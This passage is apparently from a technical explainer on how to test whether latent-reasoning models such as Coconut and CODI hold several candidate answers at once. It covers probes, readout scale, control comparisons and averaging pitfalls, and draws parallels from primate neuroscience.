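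### Training a probe for each candidate

Probes don't depend on the output matrix at all. A linear probe for zug learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ from labelled examples and computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

A simpler way to find a suitable direction is to average the hidden states from prompts that imply the same unspoken concept, then subtract the average over all concepts. When Gurnee and colleagues built probes this way, the Jacobian lens directions for 25 tokens accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance in them. Probes can therefore detect much that a lens misses, though the model may not use it.

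What a probe measures depends on its labels. A probe trained to recognise the node zug as a neighbour of the current node needs a control model, because the question already names the neighbours. Training the probe to predict whether the model will choose zug comes closer to measuring whether the model has settled on that node.

Using a separate probe for each candidate answer is the better choice for testing hypothesis superposition. A single probe that has to divide 100% between wug and zug will give 50% to each whether the state contains both names or neither. Two separate probes can tell these cases apart, because both can give a high probability or both a low one.

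### When two readouts disagree

Li and colleagues applied two readouts to the same latent steps and got different results. They used Coconut and CODI models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. They ran each question several times with random sampling and kept those that the model sometimes answered "yes" and sometimes "no". At each latent step $t$, they calculated a superposition score from the probabilities of the two answers:

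$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\, p_{\text{no}}(t)\big)$$

The score is 0 when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are equal.

One readout used teacher forcing, in which the researcher supplies the text of each possible answer and records the probability the model assigns to it. With this readout, the score was low at every step, as if the model had chosen an answer early. The other readout, a probe, gave a much higher score until the last step, when the score fell sharply. The probe's score was also higher for CODI than for Coconut. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's output settles on one answer early, while its hidden states retain the alternative for longer.

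That is possible, but the high probe score has a simpler explanation. The paper's main text describes the probe as putting the hidden state into a fixed context and taking the model's next-token probabilities, but its appendix describes a linear classifier for each step, trained to predict the final answer from equal numbers of "yes" and "no" runs.

A classifier of this kind that finds no useful information does best by giving each answer 50% every time, which produces the maximum superposition score. More generally, if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, its average score equals its error rate. For example, one that always gives 70% to one answer and is right 70% of the time has a score of 0.3 and an error rate of 30%. A high score could therefore mean only that the classifier couldn't yet predict the answer, and the score may have dropped at the last step only because the classifier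 could then predict it.

It is also unclear how much the probe could have learned from repeated runs. The latent steps in standard Coconut and CODI involve no random choices, so every run on a given question should pass through the same latent states, and the answers should differ only because of sampling once the model starts writing. If so, no probe of the latent states could tell a "yes" run from a "no" run on the same question. Li and colleagues use formulas that allow for randomness in the latent steps, but if they added any, the amount would affect the score.

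Teacher forcing has the opposite problem because the model can attend to the question and earlier steps, as well as the latent step, while it scores "yes" and "no". If it can answer directly from the question, teacher forcing will show a clear preference whatever the latent step contains. The low score is also consistent with how the questions were selected, because even if the less likely answer has a probability of 5%, ten runs have about a 40% chance of including both answers.

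The disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states contained both answers. Reporting the probe's accuracy on unseen questions at each step would help explain the disagreement. If accuracy was near 50% at the steps with high scores, the probe had found almost nothing. Positive evidence would require separate signals for the two answers, which are easier to define on ProsQA, where researchers can train a probe for each node.

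### Why entropy can't count candidates

The two readouts could also differ in scale. Suppose that wug's score is 1 higher than zug's and no other word is in play. Softmax gives wug 73% and zug 27%. Multiplying both scores by the same number keeps wug ahead but changes the probabilities:

| Scale of the scores | Gap | Wug | Zug | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 0.66 |
| Original | 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.58 |
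| Tripled | 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.19 |

The maximum entropy for two options is 0.69. All three rows could come from the same hidden state, even though the first looks like a state with two candidates and the last like a collapse. The superposition score has the same weakness, since here it equals zug's share, which ranges from 0.38 to 0.05. A probe's scale depends partly on how strongly its training penalises large weights, whereas teacher forcing uses the scale that the language model learned.

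Real models can differ greatly in how widely they spread probability over tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that in three of their four models, the top ten tokens had at least 90% of the probability on a typical arithmetic problem. In the fourth, CODI based on Llama-3.2-1B, reaching 90% took the top 5,000 tokens. This wider spread surely doesn't mean that the model held hundreds of times as many candidate answers.

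Maximum entropy also depends on vocabulary size, so raw entropy values aren't comparable between models with different vocabulary sizes. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found low entropy at every layer of fine-tuned GPT-2's latent steps. In a two-layer model trained from scratch, they found higher entropy at latent steps than at written ones. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a maximum entropy of 10.8 nats, while the small model has 40 tokens and a maximum of 3.7 nats. Comparing latent and written steps within one model is still reasonable.

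A better measure compares each candidate's score with the scores of unreachable names from the same puzzle, which are not plausible answers. If wug scores 5, zug scores 4, and the unreachable names average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then zug is six standard deviations above that average. Halving every score also halves the standard deviation, so the result is still six. Unlike zug's probability alone, this comparison also shows whether zug stands out from the unreachable names.

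Counting the active words doesn't show how many hypotheses a model holds, because one idea can activate many words. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 Jacobian lens directions were typically active at once in the middle layers of their models. After a model had read only the word "shark", for example, the readout already included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean".

### Names with several tokens, and tokens with one meaning

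Lenses score individual tokens, but the invented names in ProsQA often consist of several tokens. If "lempus" and "lorpus" both begin with the token "l", a high score for "l" could indicate either name. The ending is even less useful because almost every name shares it. Switching the model back to words avoids this problem because this method scores the whole name.

Numbers cause similar trouble. Dilgren and Wiegreffe counted the token "5" as a match for 0.5, and their search failed on a problem where the model apparently represented 30% as "30" while the reference solution used 30/100. For their most demanding test, they kept only problems where every number was a single token and appeared only once, which left 460 of the 1,319 problems in the test set. Gurnee and colleagues have extended the Jacobian lens to phrases of several tokens, but they expect the method can be improved.

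For a new experiment, the easiest solution is to give each node its own token, as Zhu and colleagues did with their two-layer network. With a pretrained model, the researcher can choose names that are single tokens, or at least names that start with different tokens. But ordinary words have meanings and associations, so the researcher should swap their roles from one puzzle to the next.

Different tokens can also stand for the same candidate. In the Bailey problem, the top two tokens at the answer position were both 140, probably one with a leading space and one without. Suppose a readout gives 40% to "wug", 40% to "wug" with a leading space and 20% to "zug". The entropy is 1.05 if these count as three options, but merging the two forms of "wug" gives an 80/20 split and lowers it to 0.50.

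Merging different spellings of a candidate's name doesn't help when the tokens name no candidate, as in the punctuation mixtures Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found with Soft Thinking. A mixture of "(" and "{", for example, represents uncertainty about syntax. Before measuring spread, the researcher should therefore list the puzzle's candidates, combine the spellings of each name, and report separately how much probability falls outside the list.

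## Control comparisons for probe results

A probe can recover zug from a latent step with 91% accuracy without having found a candidate. It may have memorised names or picked up the link from dax to zug stated in the question. Even an untrained network might give a similar result. A control repeats the measurement with one factor removed, such as the meaning of the labels, the latent step or the training. If the score stays the same, that factor wasn't needed to produce it.

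### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They probed ELMo, an early pretrained language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

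| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one, so the probe used nearly all the extra capacity to memorise. Fewer hidden units, fewer training examples and a penalty on large weights could all raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy on this task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular remedy but mostly failed to help.

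Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps the probe but isn't evidence that the layer represents grammar.

Suppose the probe for the Rex puzzle has to predict whether a name is a neighbour of the current node. A control task could give each pair of names, such as dax and zug, a random "yes" or "no" that stays the same in every puzzle. The test pairs must appear in the training set, since the probe cannot predict a random label for a new pair.

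The random-label control is most useful when names keep their roles from one puzzle to the next. If the researcher reassigns names at random in each puzzle, memorising them doesn't help with the real task. The greater danger is then that a flexible probe extracts the question's links from the hidden state and computes the neighbours itself. Random labels don't expose this because they can't be computed from the links. A better check is to start with a linear probe and report how accuracy changes as the probe gets larger.

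A probe can also use a latent step's position in the sequence as a cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could score well by recognising a state's position and predicting the usual success rate there. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate but breaks the link to individual questions. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The equivalent control for Coconut is to shuffle labels among different puzzles at the same latent step.

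When the labels form a sequence, the researcher can shuffle whole sequences between problems, so that each sequence stays consistent but belongs to the wrong problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this control on three synthetic tasks. The control probes scored no higher than position alone allowed (50%, 24% and 18%), while the real probes scored 94–100%.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best control model only has to memorise. The two tasks therefore differ in more than the meaning of their labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the probe is applied to a random network instead of a trained one. So selectivity can rise just because a hidden state makes words harder to identify.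 Low selectivity also doesn't show that the information is absent, since a probe with enough capacity to memorise may still be using information in the representation.

### How much data and complexity a probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob. Her message can be shorter when the states encode the labels more clearly.

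In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block of $t_1$ labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{block } i+1),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one.

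Suppose 800 yes-or-no labels are sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. Without a probe, this takes 800 bits. With a probe that gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block, 0.9 in the third and 0.95 in the fourth, it takes 192 bits. With a second probe, whose probabilities for those blocks are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95, it takes 377 bits. The two probes are equally good by the last block, but the second needed far more examples to get there.

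The variational version charges for the complexity of the probe instead:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label for hidden state $h_i$. The first term is the code length needed to describe the probe's weights $\theta$. It measures how far their trained distribution $\beta$ has moved from a distribution $\alpha$ that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. The second term is the code length needed to send the labels once Bob has the probe.

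Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with both versions of the description-length measure. On ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), so its selectivity would be negative. The online code was still longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was never shorter for them. The online code is the easier version to adopt because it needs only an ordinary probe, trained several times on growing amounts of data.

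A short code shows that the information is easy to extract, but not that it came from reasoning, since the question may state it outright.

### Information already in the question

The simplest way to check how much the question contributes to a probe's result is to train the same probe on the hidden state at the question's last token, before the latent steps begin. The hidden state at the marker that opens latent mode is unsuitable because Coconut uses it as its first latent step.

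If the probe recovers zug equally well from the question's last token, the latent step offers no new evidence about zug, though it may still contain the name. A high score at the last token could come from surface features of the question, such as how often each name appears and which sentences contain it, or from a search the trained model began while reading. A second baseline that uses only the surface features can separate these explanations. If it scores much lower than the probe, the model had already processed the links by the end of the question.

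Comparing zug with an unreachable name from the same puzzle tests whether the readout responds merely to a name being mentioned. The comparison is only fair if the two names are alike in other ways. In the version of the Rex puzzle where every zug is a plim, the researcher can add that every lorp is a fep and every fep is a gorple. Nothing links Rex to lorps, so fep is unreachable. Zug and fep each appear twice, once at the end of a link and once at the start, so the number of mentions can't explain a difference in score. The researcher should also shuffle the order of the sentences, because recently mentioned names may leave stronger traces.

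Larger graphs allow a simple significance test. If a puzzle has four well-matched unreachable names, zug would rank first among the five names by chance in one puzzle out of five. Over 200 puzzles, the expected count is 40, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 80 would be strong evidence that the readout responds to more than the presence of a name.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, a language model, after randomizing all its weights. They averaged its hidden states over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components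 correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for multiple tests removes the spurious correlations. Studies of latent reasoning need the same correction, since a researcher who probes twelve layers at six latent steps runs 72 tests and should expect three or four false positives at the usual 5% threshold. Méloux and colleagues consider it harder to deal with a probe result that is well above chance but no better than a random network's. More data won't fix this, because the random network does contain the information. Its layers scramble the input without erasing it, and a probe can partly unscramble it.

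Voita and Titov found such an effect in ELMo when they randomised every layer above the embeddings. A probe for parts of speech scored 95.7% on the random network and 97.8% on the trained one. The gap in description length was larger, at 294 kilobits for the random network and 192 for the trained one.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem as probes. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. To check this, they often have a language model write an explanation of a feature and test whether the explanation predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the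 larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

When Heap and colleagues replaced a token's embedding with new random noise each time the token occurred, the scores fell to near chance. The high scores therefore depended on each token having a consistent vector, which a random network passes on. But features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas features in trained networks became less tied to specific tokens in later layers.

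The method of randomising the network also matters. Heap and colleagues found that drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than using Pythia's original starting weights did. For a latent reasoning model, a demanding control would keep the trained embeddings and redraw all other weights in this way. If a probe can still recover zug, much of its success comes from the input and the architecture. Méloux and colleagues also suggest randomising one block of layers at a time, or using partly trained checkpoints, to find where and when the information appears.

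### Models trained without the proposed mechanism

A random network cannot solve the puzzles, so it differs from Coconut in almost every respect. Aswal and colleagues used closer comparisons to find out whether Coconut's apparent search depends on feeding latent steps back into the network. All their main models start from GPT-2:

| Model | What the comparison changes |
|---|---|
| Base GPT-2 | No training on the puzzles |
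| Written reasoning | Training on written solutions, without latent steps |
| Pause-as-thought | Coconut's format and staged training, but with learned vectors instead of feedback |
| Coconut with mixed stages | Feedback as in Coconut, but 30% of training updates come from other stages |
| CODI | Feedback, but with distillation instead of staged training |

Aswal and colleagues used Hao and colleagues' readout, which switches the model back to words after $k$ latent steps. The candidates were the nodes $k$ links from the start. Base GPT-2 and the written-reasoning model had never used latent steps, so the researchers inserted latent positions into them as well.

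For each step, the table gives the entropy of the candidates' scores as a share of its maximum, then how often the top-scoring candidate led to the answer. It covers only graphs with at least two candidates at that depth. There are between 439 and 486 such graphs for each of the first three steps and 182 for the fourth.

| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.47 / 65.1% | 0.48 / 63.2% | 0.26 / 85.2% | 0.14 / 92.9% |
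| Pause-as-thought | 0.51 / 64.9% | 0.48 / 71.6% | 0.23 / 88.6% | 0.13 / 97.3% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 0.46 / 90.7% | 0.32 / 89.1% | 0.37 / 86.6% | 0.38 / 70.9% |
| CODI | 0.33 / 64.4% | 0.32 / 51.0% | 0.22 / 66.7% | 0.19 / 78.6% |
| Written reasoning | 0.15 / 83.9% | 0.24 / 70.8% | 0.26 / 65.1% | 0.27 / 70.3% |
| Base GPT-2 | 0.33 / 68.8% | 0.37 / 55.6% | 0.39 / 51.3% | 0.40 / 57.7% |

Coconut's scores start spread over several candidates and later concentrate on those that lead to the answer. Hao and colleagues interpreted this pattern as breadth-first search. Pause-as-thought shows the same pattern at least as clearly, although none of its latent steps feeds into the next. It probably learned the pattern from the staged training, which rewards a model for writing the next step of the solution after a given number of latent positions. A model can do this by counting the positions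 and finding nodes at the right depth in the question.

With mixed stages the pattern reverses, and the top candidate is usually correct after one step but less often after four. This model has Coconut's feedback, so feedback alone doesn't produce the original pattern either. But Hao and colleagues also mixed in other stages with a probability of 0.3 when they trained the model for their readout, so the altered model may be closer to the original experiment than ordinary Coconut is.

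After one latent step, ordinary Coconut and pause-as-thought gave all the candidates together a raw probability that rounds to zero, so their apparently balanced scores describe how a negligible amount was divided. The mixed-stage model gave the candidates 0.97 in total, with 0.85 on nodes that lead to the answer and 0.12 on wrong ones. Regular training on partly written solutions probably kept it able to continue from the first latent step. It is the better model in which to look for competing candidates after one step, but the 0.12 is an average and could come from a few puzzles where the model strongly favoured a wrong node.

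Base GPT-2 serves as a baseline for how much of a probe result could come from surface cues in the question. With no latent steps, its top candidate led to the answer on 81.3% of graphs, compared with 63.8% for Coconut, even though it solves only 2.4% of the puzzles. Some of this is luck, since several candidates often lead to the answer, as two of the four do in the puzzle about Tom. A correct top candidate close to the start is therefore poor evidence of search. At depths of three and four links, Coconut did far better than the base model, so surface cues don't explain its results there.

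Aswal and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-1B. Pause-as-thought again matched Coconut (91.8% against 90.7% after four steps). The reversal did not recur, and the mixed-stage model's top candidate was right on 85–91% of graphs at every depth. The result about feedback therefore holds for both model families, but the effect of mixing stages depends on the model.

The logit lens and the frontier measure gave different results. In the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and pause-as-thought, the top token at every latent position in ProsQA was the marker that introduces the answer. Any information these states held about the frontier appeared only when the model continued in words.

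### Intermediate results in arithmetic

Supporters of CODI have argued that its latent steps work like a scratchpad, because the logit lens often shows intermediate results there. Aswal and colleagues tested this on GSM8k with three measures. The hit rate is the share of latent steps where a decoded token matches any intermediate result in the reference solution. Step alignment requires the results to appear in order, so the third latent step must show the third result. The superposition rate is the share of steps that show at least two different intermediate results. Each table cell gives the hit rate, superposition rate and accuracy on the problems.

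| Model | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.4% / 0.0% / 1.4% | 30.7% / 6.1% / 7.7% |
| Written reasoning | 28.2% / 7.5% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 9.4% / 53.3% |
| Pause-as-thought | 62.1% / 23.1% / 26.4% | 58.2% / 18.1% / 26.8% |
| Coconut | 45.4% / 10.7% / 35.7% | 72.5% / 29.0% / 33.2% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 42.1% / 9.4% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 0.9% / 51.7% |
| CODI | 41.5% / 12.6% / 41.8% | 30.2% / 7.8% / 44.6% |

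Higher hit rates didn't come with higher accuracy. Among the GPT-2 models with latent steps, pause-as-thought had the most hits and solved the fewest problems. On Llama, the base model, which had no training on the task, had as many hits as CODI.

The averages hide one difference between CODI and pause-as-thought on GPT-2. CODI's hit rate alternated between at least 70% at one step and at most 0.5% at the next, while pause-as-thought stayed at 59–66% throughout. Others had interpreted this alternation as a cycle of storing and computing. But the written-reasoning model, which had never trained with latent steps, also alternated, between 36–52% and 7–12%. On Llama, CODI's regular alternation disappeared. So the alternation isn't specific to CODI's training method, and that method doesn't reliably produce it.

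In CODI with GPT-2, step alignment was 63.9% at the first latent step, 15.3% at the third and 3.2% at the fifth. The decline occurred in every model, and Aswal and colleagues take it as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. Some of it may come from the measure, because the fifth latent step has nothing to match if a solution has only two intermediate results. Reporting alignment only for problems with enough intermediate results would give a fairer test.

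The superposition rate is also a poor measure of hypothesis superposition because two intermediate results, like 30 and 40 in the problem about Carmen's puzzles, can both belong to the correct solution. To count rival hypotheses, the researcher would need results from a competing solution, such as the total produced by a common mistake.

### Could the control hold several candidates too?

Someone who believes that Coconut holds several candidates can fairly object that pause-as-thought may hold them too. At each latent position, a pause-as-thought model can attend to the question through all its layers, so it could represent both wug and zug in one hidden state. Without feedback, it can perform successive operations only within GPT-2's 12 layers, whereas Coconut gets another 12 with each latent step. But finding two neighbours of dax takes very few operations.

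The search-like pattern appears without feedback between latent steps, so it is not evidence for that feedback. Aswal and colleagues conclude that observable patterns alone can't establish which mechanism produced them. The comparison doesn't show, however, that either model lacks competing candidates.

However, this reply does not make the pattern good evidence for superposition. If the pattern appears in 90% of networks that hold several candidates and 80% of those that hold only one, seeing it should hardly change anyone's mind. Anyone who argues that the control holds several candidates needs separate evidence, because otherwise the same argument could be used to dismiss any control.

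Testing for superposition itself requires a comparison network that holds only one candidate, such as a CoT2 network with a budget of one. The claim about feedback is best tested with a pause-token control on the two-layer network that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found to depend on its latent steps. Without feedback, that network has only two layers in which to follow three or four links. If it still showed a frontier moving outwards, the pattern would be very unlikely to come from a search that advances one link at a time.

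### An example set of controls

The table applies these controls to puzzles built like the extended Rex puzzle, with names reassigned each time. A linear probe reads the second latent step and has to distinguish wrong neighbours like zug from matched unreachable names like fep. Guessing gives 50%. **All the results are invented for illustration.**

| Comparison | Illustrative result | What it would suggest |
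|---|---|---|
| Main probe on the second latent step | 91% | Something in the state separates zug from fep |
| Random labels for pairs of names | 58% | The probe can memorise only a little |
| Real labels shuffled between puzzles at the same step | 50% | The position of the step doesn't explain the result |
| Same probe on the question's last token | 72% | The question accounts for part of the score |
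| Average probe output for each name | zug 0.84, fep 0.11 | The probe responds to more than a mention in the question |
| Same network with random weights above the embeddings | 64% | Input and architecture account for some of the score |
| Pause-token network with the same training | 89% | Feedback between latent steps isn't needed |
| Same architecture trained to hold one candidate | 73% | The probe can tell one candidate from several |

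A researcher could reasonably conclude from these results that the latent step carries information about zug beyond what the question's last token provides, and that this doesn't depend on feedback. If the one-candidate network had also scored 91%, the probe would be detecting something other than a second candidate, such as the link from dax to zug in the question.

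## Separating simultaneous candidates from averages and alternation

A probe for wug and a probe for zug can both pass the controls above even if no hidden state contains both names. The results could come from averaging over puzzles, or from a hidden state that alternates between the names from one latent step to the next.

### How averaging creates a false mixture

Suppose one network gives wug 100% on half of its puzzles and zug 100% on the other half, while another gives each name 50% on every puzzle. Averaged over all puzzles, both networks give each name 50%.

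Entropy separates the two networks if the researcher calculates it for each puzzle before averaging. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and an even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit. If $p_i$ is the distribution on puzzle $i$ and $\bar p$ is the mean over all $n$ puzzles, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p).$$

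The KL divergence, $\sum_k p_{ik} \log_2 (p_{ik}/\bar p_k)$, measures how far a puzzle's distribution is from the mean. Writing out the logarithm splits each divergence into $-H(p_i)$ and a term that averages to $H(\bar p)$, which gives the identity. So the entropy of the mean equals the average entropy within a puzzle plus the divergence between puzzles:

| Wug/zug split on individual puzzles | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy within a puzzle | Divergence between puzzles |
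|---|---|---|---|
| Half 100/0, half 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half 90/10, half 10/90 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Half 70/30, half 30/70 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| All 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mean is 50/50 in every row. Only the entropy within a puzzle bears on hypothesis superposition, and the figure reported for it is itself an average over puzzles. A value of 0.5 bits could come from an 89/11 split on every puzzle, or from an even split on half the puzzles and complete collapse to one hypothesis on the rest. A histogram of the entropies for individual puzzles distinguishes the two cases.

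Ranking the candidates within each puzzle before averaging partly solves the problem, because 100/0 and 0/100 then both count as 100% for the top candidate. Hao and colleagues did this when they compared the top one, two and three candidates. But a mean share of 75% for the top candidate could still come from a 75/25 split on every puzzle, or from 100/0 on half the puzzles and 50/50 on the rest.

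If a paper reports only totals, separate probes for the two names still allow a rough check of whether both are present at once. Suppose one probe detects wug on 90% of puzzles and another detects zug on 84%. These add up to 174%, so both names must appear together on at least 74% of puzzles. If each probe fires on only 50%, the overlap could be zero. This check assumes the probes are accurate, and it doesn't work for a readout that has to divide 100% between two names, like the one behind Li and colleagues' superposition score.

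Puzzles are not the only thing that researchers average over:

| Averaged over | How one candidate at a time can look like two | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The state holds wug on some puzzles and zug on others | Plot the scores for each puzzle |
| Training runs | One network favours the branch named first, another the branch named last | Report each network separately |
| Layers | Middle layers hold wug and later layers hold zug | Take both scores from one layer |
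| Positions | The state at one token holds wug and the state at the next holds zug | Take both scores from one position |
| Latent steps | The network alternates between wug and zug | Take both scores from one step |

### Gradual narrowing or sudden collapse

Averaging also hides how a network drops a candidate. Suppose zug has a 50% share until the network discards it, which happens at latent steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 in equal numbers of puzzles. Zug's mean share then falls smoothly, from 50% at the first step to 37.5%, 25%, 12.5% and 0%. A network that weakened zug by 12.5 points at each step on every puzzle would have the same means, but the spread between puzzles would differ. At step 3, abrupt discarding would leave zug with 50% on half the puzzles and 0% on the rest, a standard deviation of 25 points, while gradual weakening would leave it with 25% on every puzzle. The gradual narrowing that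 Hao and colleagues observed in Coconut comes from a summary of the whole test set, so it could reflect either process.

Neuroscientists have argued about the same ambiguity for more than a decade. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports their overall direction by looking at one of two targets. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the parietal cortex respond to one of the targets. On average, their firing rate ramps up before the monkey chooses that target and down before it chooses the other. Researchers have usually interpreted the ramp as evidence accumulating towards a decision.

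Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, tested whether the ramp could come from sudden jumps at different times on different trials. They fitted two models to each of 40 neurons, without using the monkey's choices. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifts up or down with random fluctuations until it reaches an upper limit. In the stepping model, the rate stays at an undecided level and then jumps once, to a high or a low value.

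Stepping gave the better account of 31 neurons, according to a score that rewards a good fit and penalises flexibility. Among neurons with a clear difference (more than 10 points), 25 favoured stepping and 6 favoured ramping. Both models reproduced the average firing rates fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 for stepping and 0.78 for ramping. They differed much more in how well they predicted the variation between trials, where the figures were 0.40 and −0.49. (A negative $R^2$ is worse than always predicting the mean.)

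Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”* that the comparison between the stepping and ramping models was unfair. They estimated that the monkeys based each decision on only 70 to 310 milliseconds of a display that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and that this period could have started at any point. The stepping model could place its jump anywhere, but the ramping model had to start at a fixed time, so it would fit badly even if the neurons did ramp. They also pointed out that the method sometimes classified simulated ramps as steps. In another experiment, where monkeys saw a sequence of shapes that each carried some evidence, LIP neurons changed their firing by graded amounts after each shape, and later shapes had no less effect than earlier ones. If each neuron could jump only once, the effect should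 have shrunk as more neurons jumped.

Latimer and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”* (2016) that these points did not affect their finding that steps described most of the neurons better than the standard ramping model did. That finding depended heavily on the choice of ramping model. In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019), Zoltowski and colleagues gave the ramping model a minimum firing rate and let the response level off at high values. The revised model accounted for about as many neurons as stepping did. In other data, *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* also reports that about half of single trials were classified as ramps and half as steps.

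A single neuron fires too irregularly to reveal its underlying rate on one trial. Latimer and colleagues also acknowledged that a population could ramp even if every neuron in it stepped, as long as the neurons stepped at different times. Recording many neurons at once addresses both problems, but LIP neurons that respond to the same place are scattered, so it is hard to record enough of them together (*Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*). Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) did so in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*. In their commentary *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) consider the recordings further evidence for gradual accumulation.

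Language models avoid most of this trouble. Researchers can record the whole hidden state exactly, and in standard Coconut the same puzzle always produces the same latent steps, so they can plot zug's score on each puzzle. The main limitation is that six latent steps are too few to distinguish a sudden drop from a steep decline. Reading every layer increases this to 72 readings for GPT-2, but the readout then has to be comparable across layers.

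The dispute over the starting time also applies here. A researcher who fits models of gradual narrowing and sudden collapse should give both the same freedom over when the change begins. It also helps to check first that the comparison correctly classifies simulated puzzles of each kind.

### Two plans or one?

A closer parallel to the Rex fork is a monkey that sees two possible targets for a reach and doesn't yet know which one is right. Cisek and Kalaska reported in 2005 that neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to plan arm movements, seemed to represent both reaches while the monkeys waited. They recorded the neurons one at a time and averaged their activity over trials.

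In *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task* (2018), Dekleva, Kording and Miller trained two monkeys on a similar task and recorded more than 100 neurons at once. The two targets appeared on opposite sides of the screen and disappeared before a cue showed which one was correct. On average across trials, the neurons tuned to one target and those tuned to the other both became more active, as in the earlier work.

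Cisek and Kalaska used a control to rule out the possibility that a monkey guesses one target and switches later if it was wrong. Dekleva and colleagues ran this control on simulated data in which every trial contained only one plan. It correctly showed no sign of two plans when the simulated monkey guessed at random, but it failed when the monkey nearly always guessed the same target. A neuron tuned to that favourite is then active on almost every trial, including those where the cue later points to the other target, so sorting trials by the cue shows activity for both targets. The real monkeys did have favourites, which accounted for about 75% of their early plans.

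To examine single trials, Dekleva and colleagues reduced the population's activity to ten dimensions and found the region it occupied while the monkey planned each reach with only one target on the screen. They then gave each moment in the two-target trials a score from 0 to 1. Activity close to the region for one target scored near 0, and activity close to both regions scored near 1. The table shows how much of the activity scored above 0.2:

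| Activity | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials with one target | 3% | 1% |
| Real trials with two targets | 6% | 3% |
| Simulated trials with two plans | 84% | 87% |

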